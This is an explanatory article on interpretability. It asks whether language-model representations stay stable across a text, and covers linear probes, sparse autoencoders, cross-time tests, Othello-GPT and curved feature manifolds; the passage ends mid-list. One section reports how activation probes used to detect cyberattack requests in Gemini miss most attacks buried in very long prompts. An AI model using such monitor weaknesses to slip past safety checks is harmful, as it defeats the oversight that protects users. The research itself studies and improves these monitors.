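# Do language models represent things in a stable way over time? Probing methods and their limits

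## Activations, token positions and probes

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word, or fragment of a word, is to come next. In the process, it produces a vector, a long list of numbers, for every word at every stage of the computation. Interpretability researchers study what these vectors encode. With fairly simple statistical tools, they can often recover whether a statement is true, or which object a passage has placed in which box. These results usually come from one place in a text, often the last word. They do not establish whether the same pattern of numbers has the same meaning a sentence later, or a hundred pages later. Answering that question requires some knowledge of how the model computes the vectors.

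### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, which process all the words of a text through the same stack of layers. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a common test of whether a model can keep track of things. The test begins with "The apple is in Box 1" and ends some sentences later with the unfinished line "Box 1 contains the". The model passes if it continues with "apple".

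A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. "The apple is in Box 1" becomes roughly six tokens ("The", "apple", "is", "in", "Box" and "1"). Each has a token position, from 1 to 6, and in this subject "time" mostly means token position. The model then looks up a starting vector for each token in a large table. At this point the vector for "apple" depends only on the word, not on the sentence around it.

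The layers add the rest. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write each layer as two additions. At every position, an attention block computes a vector and adds it to what is already there, and then a feed-forward block does the same:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The activation at a given token and layer is the vector the model has computed there. In most work on this subject, that vector is the residual stream after that layer. GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers, so our six tokens would produce 576 activations.

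A feed-forward block works on one position at a time, and attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns weights only to the current position and earlier ones. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by learned matrices, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the current position's stream.

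So the activations at "apple" can combine "The" and "apple", but they contain no information about Box 1, because "Box 1" comes later in the text. The model can combine the whole statement only at "1". To predict the next token, it multiplies the final-layer vector at the last position by another matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities.

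### Earlier activations stay as they are

Suppose the text continues with "Move the apple to Box 2." Attention in a decoder-only transformer never draws on later tokens, so adding this sentence cannot alter any activation at an earlier position, in any layer. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) proves this property under the name causal prefix invariance. The activations at the first "apple" and at "Box 1" therefore remain unchanged. If the model represents the move at all, it does so in the activations of the new tokens.

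Engineers use this property to save computation. While a model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for every past token at each layer and head. Later tokens use the keys to set their attention weights, and the values hold the content they pick up. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) treats this store, the key-value cache, as the model's memory state. Updating it means appending the new token's entries, so earlier entries are never revised. Within a single position, a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added to the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. This overwriting stops once the token has passed through the last layer.

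A model can answer a question by retrieving a fact from the tokens that first stated it. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gave Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, passages describing the contents of seven boxes and traced how it completed "Box F contains the". With all other heads disabled, 72 attention heads matched the full model's accuracy of 66%, against 14% by chance. The last of these heads put most of their attention weight on the correct answer, "apple", in the opening description and retrieved it from there. No objects moved between boxes in these passages, so the experiment shows only how the model retrieves a fixed fact, not what happens when facts change.

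Linear-attention layers, which some models use in place of standard attention, are a real exception. They keep one matrix S of fixed size and change it at every token. In the basic form that *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) gives, the update is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜᵀvₜ

where kₜ and vₜ are the new token's key and value. A model built from such layers does carry a single running memory. Llama, Gemma and most of the other open models in probing studies use standard attention, so for them the picture of separate, permanent records holds. (These models are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026. Researchers work with them because probing needs direct access to activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders.)

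### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from another model's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists what an experiment needs: the original model, the probe, a data set with labels for the property, and a measure of performance. The usual choice is a linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it computes

ŷ = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of the same length, and b is a single number. The product w·h is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the total, w·h + b, into a number between 0 and 1. For example, suppose a toy activation has two entries, h = (1, 0.5), and the probe has w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. Then w·h + b = 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2, and σ(2) is about 0.88, so the probe gives the property a probability of about 88%.

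The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it, so changing h at right angles to w doesn't affect the score. Researchers mean this kind of direction when they write that a model has a linear direction for truth or sentiment. For a property with several values, such as the number of a box, the probe has one direction per value and predicts the value with the highest score.

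To train a probe, researchers run the model on labelled texts, save the activations from one layer, and adjust w and b until the predictions fit the labels. The model's own weights do not change. A typical training objective, from *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), averages over all examples the loss

−[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)]

where y is the true label, 0 or 1, and adds a penalty α‖w‖² on large weights. The penalty matters because an activation has thousands of entries. With that many numbers to choose from, a probe can fit accidents of its training examples.

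For the same reason, a probe should be judged only by its performance on examples outside its training set. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted probes for factuality on 90% of a set of questions and held out the other 10%. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe for truth that used activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and classified 94% of test statements correctly.

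A probe's accuracy can be misleading on its own, though. Tang and colleagues trained 100 probes, one for each object in their data, to predict whether that object was in the box the passage asked about. A box never held more than three objects, so probes that always answered "no" would have been right at least 97% of the time. They therefore also reported accuracy for only the objects mentioned in the passage. Belinkov argues more generally that a probe's score needs a baseline, such as the accuracy of always guessing the most common label or of running the same probe on a model with random weights. He also warns that a high score shows a correlation but doesn't establish that the model uses the property to make its predictions.

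The experimenter must also decide which token position to probe. Many use the last token of the prompt because, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, attention gives it access to every earlier token. Others average the probe's score over all tokens. Either way, the probe has been fitted only to activations from certain kinds of position.

### Directions, superposition and the tools built on them

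Why should anything as simple as a linear probe work? The standard answer is the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Zhang and McCoy (2026) give in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, every concept has its own vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A concept here can be anything from "the text is in Arabic" to "this is about the Eiffel Tower". The formula has no term for token position, so read literally, it gives each concept the same vector everywhere in a text.

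A model needs far more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that they are nearly so, and that only a few concepts are present at once. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, point out that this would explain the success of linear probes. If w points along the vector for concept k, then

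w·h = w·cₖ + (the sum of w·cᵢ over the other concepts present)

and every term in the bracket is small, because the directions are almost perpendicular, and there are few such terms, because most concepts are absent. The probe recovers its concept with a little noise.

The hypothesis has known gaps. Some concepts, such as days of the week, seem to lie along curves rather than single directions. A plain sum also does not record how items are ordered or paired. Zhang and McCoy show this with number sequences, where the set {2, 1, 7} does not distinguish 2, 1, 7 from 2, 7, 1. Similarly, adding up "apple", "pear", "Box 1" and "Box 2" would not record which fruit is in which box, so a model needs some further signal for the pairing. Even so, many of the field's tools start from the assumption that representations are linear.

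A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, looks for the directions without labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, training minimizes

‖h − zD‖² + λR(z)

where the rows of D are the directions, z lists how strongly each is active, and R penalizes using many at once. Researchers then inspect the texts on which a direction is most active and give it a name. How well this works is still in dispute, and one line of criticism concerns what the method assumes about time.

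Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output. Zhang and McCoy used the prompt "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "actor", and a second prompt with "linguist" in place of "actor". They copied one activation from the linguist run into the same layer and position of the actor run. If the answer changes to "linguist", that activation carries the information that determined the answer. Copying affected the answer at the subject's token in early layers and at the final token in late layers. This fits the account that attention moves information forward.

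Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. In the best-known case, which Beckmann and Queloz (2025) retell in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers took an SAE direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet and held the activation along it at ten times its normal maximum. When they asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the bridge, instead of its usual answer that it was an AI without a body.

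### The question

Suppose a probe recovers the apple's box from the activations at the end of the first sentence. If the same w and b still work at the tenth sentence, after two moves and a change of subject, the model represents the apple's location in a stable way, at least as measured by this probe. If they fail, the location may be missing from the later activations, or the model may represent it along a different direction.

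Researchers using the tools above usually assume that representations are stable. A researcher who names an SAE direction after looking at the examples that activate it most strongly will apply that name wherever the direction is active. Someone who steers with a vector expects it to have the same effect early and late in a text. Lampinen and colleagues describe consistent meaning throughout a sequence as a fundamental assumption behind the usual interpretation of SAEs, and they report conversations in which that assumption fails.

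The answer also matters to companies, because they now use probes to guard commercial systems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google has since deployed. They trained their probes on short prompts. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 13.69% of short attack prompts, but it missed 99.13% when the researchers placed such requests among whole codebases, in prompts near the model's limit of about a million tokens.

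The probe missed attacks in long prompts mostly because it averaged over all the tokens, and a few suspicious tokens hardly move an average over a million. When the researchers trained a linear probe in the same way but took the highest value of a short running average, the miss rate on long prompts fell to 1.73%, so the direction for "attack" still responded to attacks in long texts. However, false alarms on harmless long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%. The direction may be less specific in long texts, or a maximum over a million tokens may simply have more chances to produce a false alarm, and these error rates alone are not enough to tell which.

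## What it means for a representation to be stable over time

For a language model, "over time" usually means one of three things. The most basic is token position. A stable code for the apple's location would look the same at position 6 as at position 600. The second is conversation turns, which studies of chat models often count. Lampinen and colleagues treat a user's message and the model's reply as one turn, and the empty prompt before any message as turn 0. A turn can run to hundreds of tokens, so a comparison between turn 1 and turn 5 changes both the position and a great deal of content. The third is generation steps, which count the tokens the model writes itself. Each step adds one position, and the model computes the activation there exactly as it would if someone else had written the token. The only difference is in the text, because a model's own output consists mostly of tokens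 it gave a high probability.

Differences between layers or between stages of training can also be mistaken for changes over time. Early and late layers may encode a property differently even at a single token, so a fair test of stability over a text compares activations from one layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested stability across training by moving probes between base models and their further-trained versions. On the tokens of the test passages, the probes lost at most 0.15 d′ on average across models (d′ measures how far apart two classes lie relative to their spread), so the code hardly changed between versions. This doesn't establish stability over a text, because either version could still use one code at position 6 and another at position 600.

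### Four premises

The claim that a model represents a property in a stable way combines four premises. Take the day of the week as the property:

1. The values lie on a low-dimensional shape. The seven days might sit around a closed curve, for example, and the two values of a yes-or-no property might sit at two points on a line.
2. The mapping from value to shape is the same at all times. Tuesday has the same place on the curve at every position.
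3. The shape keeps its meaning. The place that stood for Tuesday early in the text has not come to stand for, say, "the day after the one just mentioned".
4. The model uses the shape. If a researcher moves an activation from Tuesday's place to Wednesday's, the model's output changes to match.

A representation can keep its geometry while its meaning changes. Suppose two clusters of activations stay in place throughout a conversation, but the cluster that contained true statements at the start contains false ones at the end. Measuring only the geometry would show no change. Lampinen and colleagues report flips much like this. A representation can also keep both its geometry and its meaning but have no effect on the output, which probing cannot reveal.

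The premises therefore need different evidence. The geometry of activations at one position is evidence only about the shape. Testing the mapping requires comparing positions, and testing the meaning requires labels that come from outside the model and stay correct as the context changes. Testing the last premise requires an intervention such as patching or steering.

### Stronger and weaker kinds of stability

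To compare positions, it helps to write the activation at time t, in one fixed layer, as

hₜ = φₜ(zₜ) + pₜ + noise

Here zₜ is the value of the property at time t, φₜ is the mapping from values to vectors, and pₜ is whatever depends on position alone. The noise term covers everything else, including the other concepts in the activation. When a text mentions several entities, z must also include which attribute belongs to which entity. Models seem to mark these pairings with separate signals called binding IDs.

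A representation is stable over time if its code, φₜ, stays the same, though the value zₜ can change. When someone moves the apple to Box 2, a stable code should give a different vector, just as the mercury in a thermometer moves while the scale stays put.

For the same reason, a code can be stable even if the statistics of the activations drift. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of activations at fixed positions across many texts, meaning the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data. This number rose steadily with position in both language models tested, so the activations are clearly not stationary. But a model could produce this result by representing more and more things as a text goes on, while representing each one in the same way throughout.

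This table lists kinds of stability from strictest to loosest, and a representation that meets one condition also meets those below it.

| Kind of stability | Condition | A probe fitted at one time and tested at another |
|---|---|---|
| Identical code | φₜ = φ and pₜ is constant | Works as well as before, if the noise is similar |
| Same code plus a position-dependent shift | φₜ = φ but pₜ varies | Still ranks the values correctly, but its threshold may be wrong |
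| Same code up to a linear map | φₜ = Aₜφ for some matrix Aₜ, plus any shift | May fail or even invert, but works again after a correction by the right linear map |
| Decodable at each time | No relation between the φₜ | Offers no guarantee; only a fresh probe for each time is sure to work |

A shift in activations can make a probe less accurate by moving scores across its threshold. Suppose "yes" examples score +1, "no" examples score −1, and the threshold is zero. If a later position adds 1.5 to every score, the two groups score 2.5 and 0.5, so the probe classifies every example as "yes". Its accuracy on a balanced test set falls to 50%, although every "yes" example still scores above every "no" example. Subtracting the average activation at each position corrects the problem, as long as the mix of "yes" and "no" examples is the same at each position.

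Such shifts are common, but their size varies between models. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged activations at each position over 6,400 texts. The averages traced a smooth curve, often a spiral, in about a dozen dimensions or fewer. On a scale where all the variation in the activations counts as 1, this position part measured 0.84 in GPT-2 (2019) and 0.14 in Llama 2 (2023) on the same collection of web text. It was also nearly perpendicular to the part that depended on a text's topic, with an average cosine similarity of 0.05 in GPT-2 and 0.19 in Llama 2. The shift should therefore have little effect on a probe for topic. However, these averages cannot rule out that a property's direction rotates from one position to the next, because averaging would cancel out the property and leave it in the leftover term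 of the decomposition.

Finding that a representation keeps the same code up to a linear map means little for a yes-or-no property, because some linear map will always take one pair of opposite points to another. The finding is more informative for a property with many values. If the seven days of the week keep their order and spacing around a curve while the whole curve rotates, a researcher can fit the map on five of the days and check whether it puts the other two in the right places.

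A transformer's architecture favours a stable code. Attention heads multiply the activations at every position by the same learned matrices, so later layers can most easily pick up a property that always lies along the same direction. But a model does not have to use a stable code, as Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) point out in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*. They write activations in almost the form above, with a separate matrix of codes for every position. A moving code can even be useful. According to *From Thought to Action* (2025), a study of how the brain produces language, such a code lets researchers decode each letter without interference from its neighbours. A language model may face a similar problem when one activation has to hold several earlier items at once.

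### The cross-time test

The direct way to tell a stable code from a dynamic one is to fit a probe at one time, test it at every time, and repeat this for each training time. The scores form a square grid, with training times down one side and test times along the other. Neuroscientists have used this test on brain recordings for years. *From Thought to Action* describes a stable code as filling a square block of the grid with high scores, and a dynamic code as giving high scores only along the diagonal, where training and test times match.

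A low cross-time score does not by itself establish a dynamic code. A probe fitted at time 1 may do badly at time 2 simply because the information has faded. Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, therefore required the cross-time score to fall below both of the matching same-time scores. If the information had only faded, a probe fitted and tested at time 2 would also score low.

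Their four monkeys had to remember where a spot had flashed on a screen and look there after a delay. The activity pattern for each location changed while the monkeys processed and stored the cue, then settled later in the delay. The geometry stayed the same throughout, in that locations with similar patterns at one time also had similar patterns at another. In the terms used above, the monkeys' code was roughly the same over time up to a linear map, but not identical.

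Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how similar a language model's activations are at different positions in a text, without using labels. They took the average dot product of two activations a given number of tokens apart, after subtracting the mean and rescaling. A concept adds to this average only if the model represents it along similar directions in both places. In five open models, from Pythia-160M to Gemma 2 9B, the total similarity over all distances grew with layer depth, and so did the number of consecutive tokens over which a typical SAE feature stayed active. To test whether the two were connected, they removed a single long-lasting feature from the stretches of text where it was active. This reduced the similarity by 3% to 13%, while removing a briefly active feature reduced it by less than 1%.

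So at least some directions carry the same content over long stretches. It is still unclear how common this is, because each SAE feature has a fixed direction by construction. A concept whose direction changed would appear as a series of short-lived features or not at all. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest comparing every coordinate at one position with every coordinate at the other, which would also detect representations whose direction changes.

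### A code that rotates

A small example shows how far the results of a cross-time test can diverge from what is in the activations. Let z be +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", and suppose the model writes it along a direction that turns by 10 degrees at every step:

hₜ = z [cos(10° × t) u + sin(10° × t) v] + noise

The vectors u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. At step 0 the direction is u, so a probe fitted there has w = u. For a "yes" example at step t, its average score is cos(10° × t), and for a "no" example it is the negative of that. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 in each direction, the results are:

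| Step | Average score for "yes" | Accuracy of the probe from step 0 | Accuracy of a fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 98% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 96% | 98% |
| 6 | 0.50 | 84% | 98% |
| 8 | 0.17 | 64% | 98% |
| 9 | 0.00 | 50% | 98% |
| 12 | −0.50 | 16% | 98% |
| 18 | −1.00 | 2% | 98% |

At step 9 the old probe performs at chance, and at step 18 it is wrong almost every time, even though the information is equally easy to recover at every step and "yes" and "no" always lie the same distance apart. By step 3 the direction has turned 30 degrees, but accuracy has dropped by only two points. High accuracy across a short gap is therefore weak evidence that the code has stayed the same, so it is worth reporting the scores themselves.

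Training one probe on all the steps together doesn't help. In a full turn of 36 steps, every direction is reversed 18 steps later, so a fixed linear probe is wrong at each step as often as it is right 18 steps later, and its average accuracy over the turn is exactly 50%.

The outcome changes if the model also writes a weaker copy of the property along a fixed third direction, say 0.5z along a vector s perpendicular to u and v. A probe fitted at step 0 would rely mostly on u and would still be wrong more often than right at step 18. A probe trained on all the steps would use s instead of u and v, and it would be right 84% of the time at every step. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a review, describes something similar in the prefrontal cortex, where activity patterns change over time but lie within a "stable subspace" of the population's activity, so a fixed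 readout can still work. A probe can therefore fail to transfer from one time to another even when some direction works at all of them, so a careful study should also fit probes to many times at once.

### Othello: one code, two descriptions

The best-known real case comes from a model trained on the board game Othello, in which black and white take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A single move can change squares far from the new disc, so working out the board from a list of moves takes nontrivial computation.

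In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, with eight layers and 512 numbers per activation, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model received only the names of the squares played, such as C5 or F4, and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because when the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, the error rate on ordinary test games rose only to 0.02%.

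Li and colleagues then fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Using small neural networks as probes reduced the error to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model did represent the board, but not in a simple linear form. At the time this looked like evidence against the linear representation hypothesis.

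Othello-GPT's code for disc colour flips at every move. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron that responded to one arrangement of black and white discs when black was about to play, and to the same arrangement with the colours swapped when white was. He fitted one linear probe only to positions where black plays next, and another to positions where white does. Each probe was nearly perfect on its own kind of position and worked fairly well on the other kind once he reversed its answers. The two probes' directions were almost exact negatives of each other. This is a cross-time test, and its result matches the rotating code with a turn of 180 degrees per step.

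For an occupied square, let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let mₜ be +1 when black plays next and −1 when white does. The activation contains c × mₜ × d, where d is a fixed direction. For a given disc colour, this term changes sign at every move, so black and white cancel out when a linear probe is trained on all moves, and the probe can learn little more than which squares are empty. Let z = c × mₜ, which is +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The term is then z × d, which encodes z the same way at every move. The model's representation of the board is therefore stable if the discs are described as "mine" and "the opponent's", but not if they are described as black and white.

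In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) measured the difference on 1,000 held-out games, using the model that Li and colleagues had trained.

| Probe | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, for black, white or empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, for black, white or empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, for mine, the opponent's or empty | 99.6% |

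The nonlinear probe probably succeeded, Nanda suggests, by combining two linear features: whose disc it is and who is to move.

Researchers could make many codes look stable by redefining the property whenever a cross-time test fails, so the new description needs other evidence, and it has some. If every disc changes colour, black's legal moves become white's, so a model that represents discs as the current player's or the opponent's needs only one set of rules. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. When they added the direction to the activations to change who owned a disc, the model's predictions differed from the legal moves on the altered board by 0.10 squares on average, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. They took the episode as a warning about "projecting our preconceptions" onto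 a model.

Even in the better description, the code is only approximately stable over a whole game. Nanda left the first and last five moves out of his training data, partly because the residual stream at the first move was about 20 times as large as at any other move. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. At that stage, the model often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can read the full board.

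Later work has mostly strengthened the finding. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) recovered the board with linear probes even from a single-layer model, and *MetaOthello* (2026) found that probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" also work in models trained on variants of the game or on a mix of two variants. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on the game and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching their features to the board without supervision.

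*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) checks the original numbers against a baseline that predicts the board without computing any flips, using only who played on each square and how long ago. This baseline gets about 80% of the board right. In Garg's replication, a linear probe for black and white reached 74.5%, which is below the baseline, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" reached 98.6%, which closes 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score.

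The linear probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on 64 squares, but there may be an even better description. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, matched the linear probes' 99% accuracy with a probe that learns one vector per square, one vector per state and a rule for combining them. This probe has 57.5% as many parameters, and the linear probes' directions can be derived from it almost exactly. In this account, the 192 directions are projections of a single structure in which all the squares share the same code for ownership.

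All of these tests check whether the code is the same from one move to the next. Different sequences of moves can produce the same board, and a stable code should also be the same for all of them. This holds less well for a model that Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games instead of random ones. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts Vafa and colleagues' finding that such a model can predict a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. A probe that reads the board correctly after both openings would not reveal this difference.

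## How curved structures are found in activations

Each square in Othello has only three states, so a few directions are enough to describe it. Years, temperatures and dates have many ordered values, and a model's representation of them can form a curved shape. If each month's activations lie between those of the months before and after it, the twelve months form a loop, with December next to January. Researchers call a shape like this a feature manifold, though showing that it is a manifold in the mathematical sense takes further tests. They need to find the shape before they can check whether it stays the same over a text. A linear probe isn't enough to find it, because it reads only one direction and a loop or spiral takes up several.

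### From concepts to curves

Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space, which is a set of values with a distance between any two of them. For the years of the twentieth century, the distance might be the number of years between them. For dates in a year, it might be the number of days between them, counted the shorter way around the calendar, min(|x − y|, 365 − |x − y|), so that 31 December is one day from 1 January. The definition also covers a feature that is either present or absent, as a set with a single value.

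They then assume that an activation is a sum of vectors, one for each feature present, and consider only the direction of each vector. Their continuous correspondence hypothesis is that a continuous map φ takes each value of a feature to a different direction. If the set of values is closed and bounded, the map back from directions to values is also continuous, by a standard theorem. Such a map can stretch and bend a shape but cannot tear it or glue parts of it together. An interval of years must therefore appear in the activations as a curve that never crosses itself, the cycle of dates as a closed loop, and seven separate values as seven separate points.

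Matching topology still allows any amount of stretching. To connect the distances too, Modell and colleagues add the hypothesis that, for nearby values, the cosine similarity of two directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows:

cosine similarity of φ(z) and φ(z′) = g(d²), where g′(0) < 0

The directions have length 1, so the squared straight-line distance between two of them is 2 − 2g(d²). When the values are very close, g(d²) is about 1 + g′(0)d², which makes the straight-line distance about √(−2g′(0)) × d. Any path is made up of many such small steps. Adding them gives the theorem:

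length of a path on the curve = √(−2g′(0)) × length of the matching path among the values

The factor is the same everywhere, so it only changes the units. For example, for angles on a circle of radius 1, the cosine similarity is cos(d), which is about 1 − d²/2 for small d, so g′(0) = −1/2 and the factor is 1. The theorem concerns distances along the curve. Straight-line distances between far-apart values can be misleading, because the curve may bend back towards itself.

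Modell and colleagues tested these ideas on years in OpenAI's GPT-2 small. They used an SAE to isolate the part of each activation that concerned years, linked every point to its ten nearest neighbours, and measured how far each year was from 1900 along the links. The years came out almost perfectly in order, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman correlation above 0.99, but recent years were farther apart than their dates would predict. When the researchers replaced the plain year with log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year the model was released, the distances matched with a correlation of 0.99. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

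The order of the years is a stronger result than the match in lengths, because Modell and colleagues chose the logarithmic scale after the plain one had failed, and for any smooth curve some rescaling of the years makes the lengths match exactly. The links between neighbours are also fragile. A single false link between two distant stretches of the curve creates a shortcut, and the researchers write that they often have to prune such links by hand.

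In the theory, each feature has one map φ, which applies wherever in a text the value comes up. A curve found at only one kind of token cannot show whether the same map applies at other kinds.

### Averaging, and how Claude counts characters

The simplest way to find a curve is to vary a value in a template sentence, such as the temperature in "It is 20 degrees outside". Researchers run the model on many versions of the sentence, save the activations at one token and layer, and average the ones that share a value. They then use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the perpendicular directions along which the averages vary most, and plot the averages along the top few to see the shape.

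Averaging the activations for each value assumes that everything else in them averages out, or at least averages to the same thing for every value. The method also needs many values, because a small number of averages always fits into a few dimensions. Any seven averages fit into six dimensions, for example, so finding that the averages for the days of the week do is uninformative. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of a shape. The days and months form rings in such plots of Mistral 7B's activations, but Modell and colleagues found that the rings weave up and down in the third dimension.

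Bhalla and colleagues applied PCA to Llama 3.1-8B's activations on templates for ages, temperatures, days and colours, and found smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed smoothly.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of a single curve. It describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, breaks lines. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts the next token has to predict where each line ends. The model receives tokens of different lengths with no visual layout, so it has to add up the characters since the last line break, compare the total with the width of earlier lines, and work out whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues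 took ordinary prose, removed the line breaks, and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model put high probability on breaks in the right places.

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters so far with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. When the researchers averaged the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA, the averages lay on a twisting curve, not the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance in these averages. The curve looked like a helix in the first three directions and had a more complicated twist in the other three.

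Both results can be true because a linear probe can recover the count from one direction and miss the rest of the curve. Similarly, someone climbing a spiral staircase gains height at a steady rate, so you can tell from their height alone how far they have come, even though their path curves.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve would serve the model better than a line, partly because of resolution. Keeping 150 counts apart on a line would require very long vectors for the large counts, while giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart with vectors of similar length.

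The other reason is that the model can rotate a curve. Some attention heads multiply the vectors for the current count and the line width by matrices that line up each count with a slightly larger width. This raises the cosine similarity of the best-matching pairs from about 0.25 in the residual stream to nearly 1. Each of these heads therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. If the count and width were encoded along a straight line, comparing them would mean multiplying two numbers, and the product would not peak as the count approached the width. One head cannot tell 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

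To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues first removed it by setting the activations' components along the top PCA directions to zero in one early layer. They compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same size. Removing the curve greatly worsened the model's predictions where the next token was a line break, and had little effect elsewhere. Removing a subspace can also destroy unrelated content that shares it, but they consider this less likely here because the count is active almost all the time, which leaves little room for anything else.

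The researchers also substituted one character count for another by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for a different one, in three adjacent early layers and at the last two tokens. They did this in a passage with lines of about 50 characters, where the last line ended with "also called" after 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The substitution changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when it was made only within the six dimensions.

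The study also suggests that the curve rotates little as a text goes on, at least over the length of these passages. The averages pooled tokens from across the passages, so a count of 42 could come from an early line or a late one. If the curve rotated substantially, pooling would blur it and one linear probe for all positions would do badly, but the probe's R² was 0.985. Training a probe on the first few lines and testing it on the later ones would check this more directly.

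### Families of probes

Besides averaging activations, researchers can look for the directions that best separate each value from the others and study how those directions change along the range. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 logistic probes, one for each character count, with a typical error of about five characters. Each probe responded most strongly to its own count and less to counts further away, but its response rose slightly again at greater distances. This pattern, which they call "ringing", follows from packing many directions into few dimensions. If neighbouring directions must be similar and distant ones can't all be perpendicular, some point partly away from each other and others partly back towards each other.

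Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) turned families of this kind into a general method, linear field probing, in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. An ordinary linear probe has a single vector w, whose end is one point in activation space. A linear field probe has a vector w(z) for every value z in a range, so the ends of its vectors form a copy of the whole range in activation space. They prove that the geometry of this copy determines which functions of z a linear probe can read.

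In practice, researchers divide the range into steps and train one multiclass probe. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, did this for the mean of a list of random numbers that Llama-3.2-1B had read, with nine possible means from 300 to 700. They made four checks:

- **Separability.** The probe identified the right mean on held-out data 87% of the time at the lowest layer and 99% at the highest.
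- **Continuity.** Probe vectors for nearby means were similar, and the similarity changed smoothly along the range.
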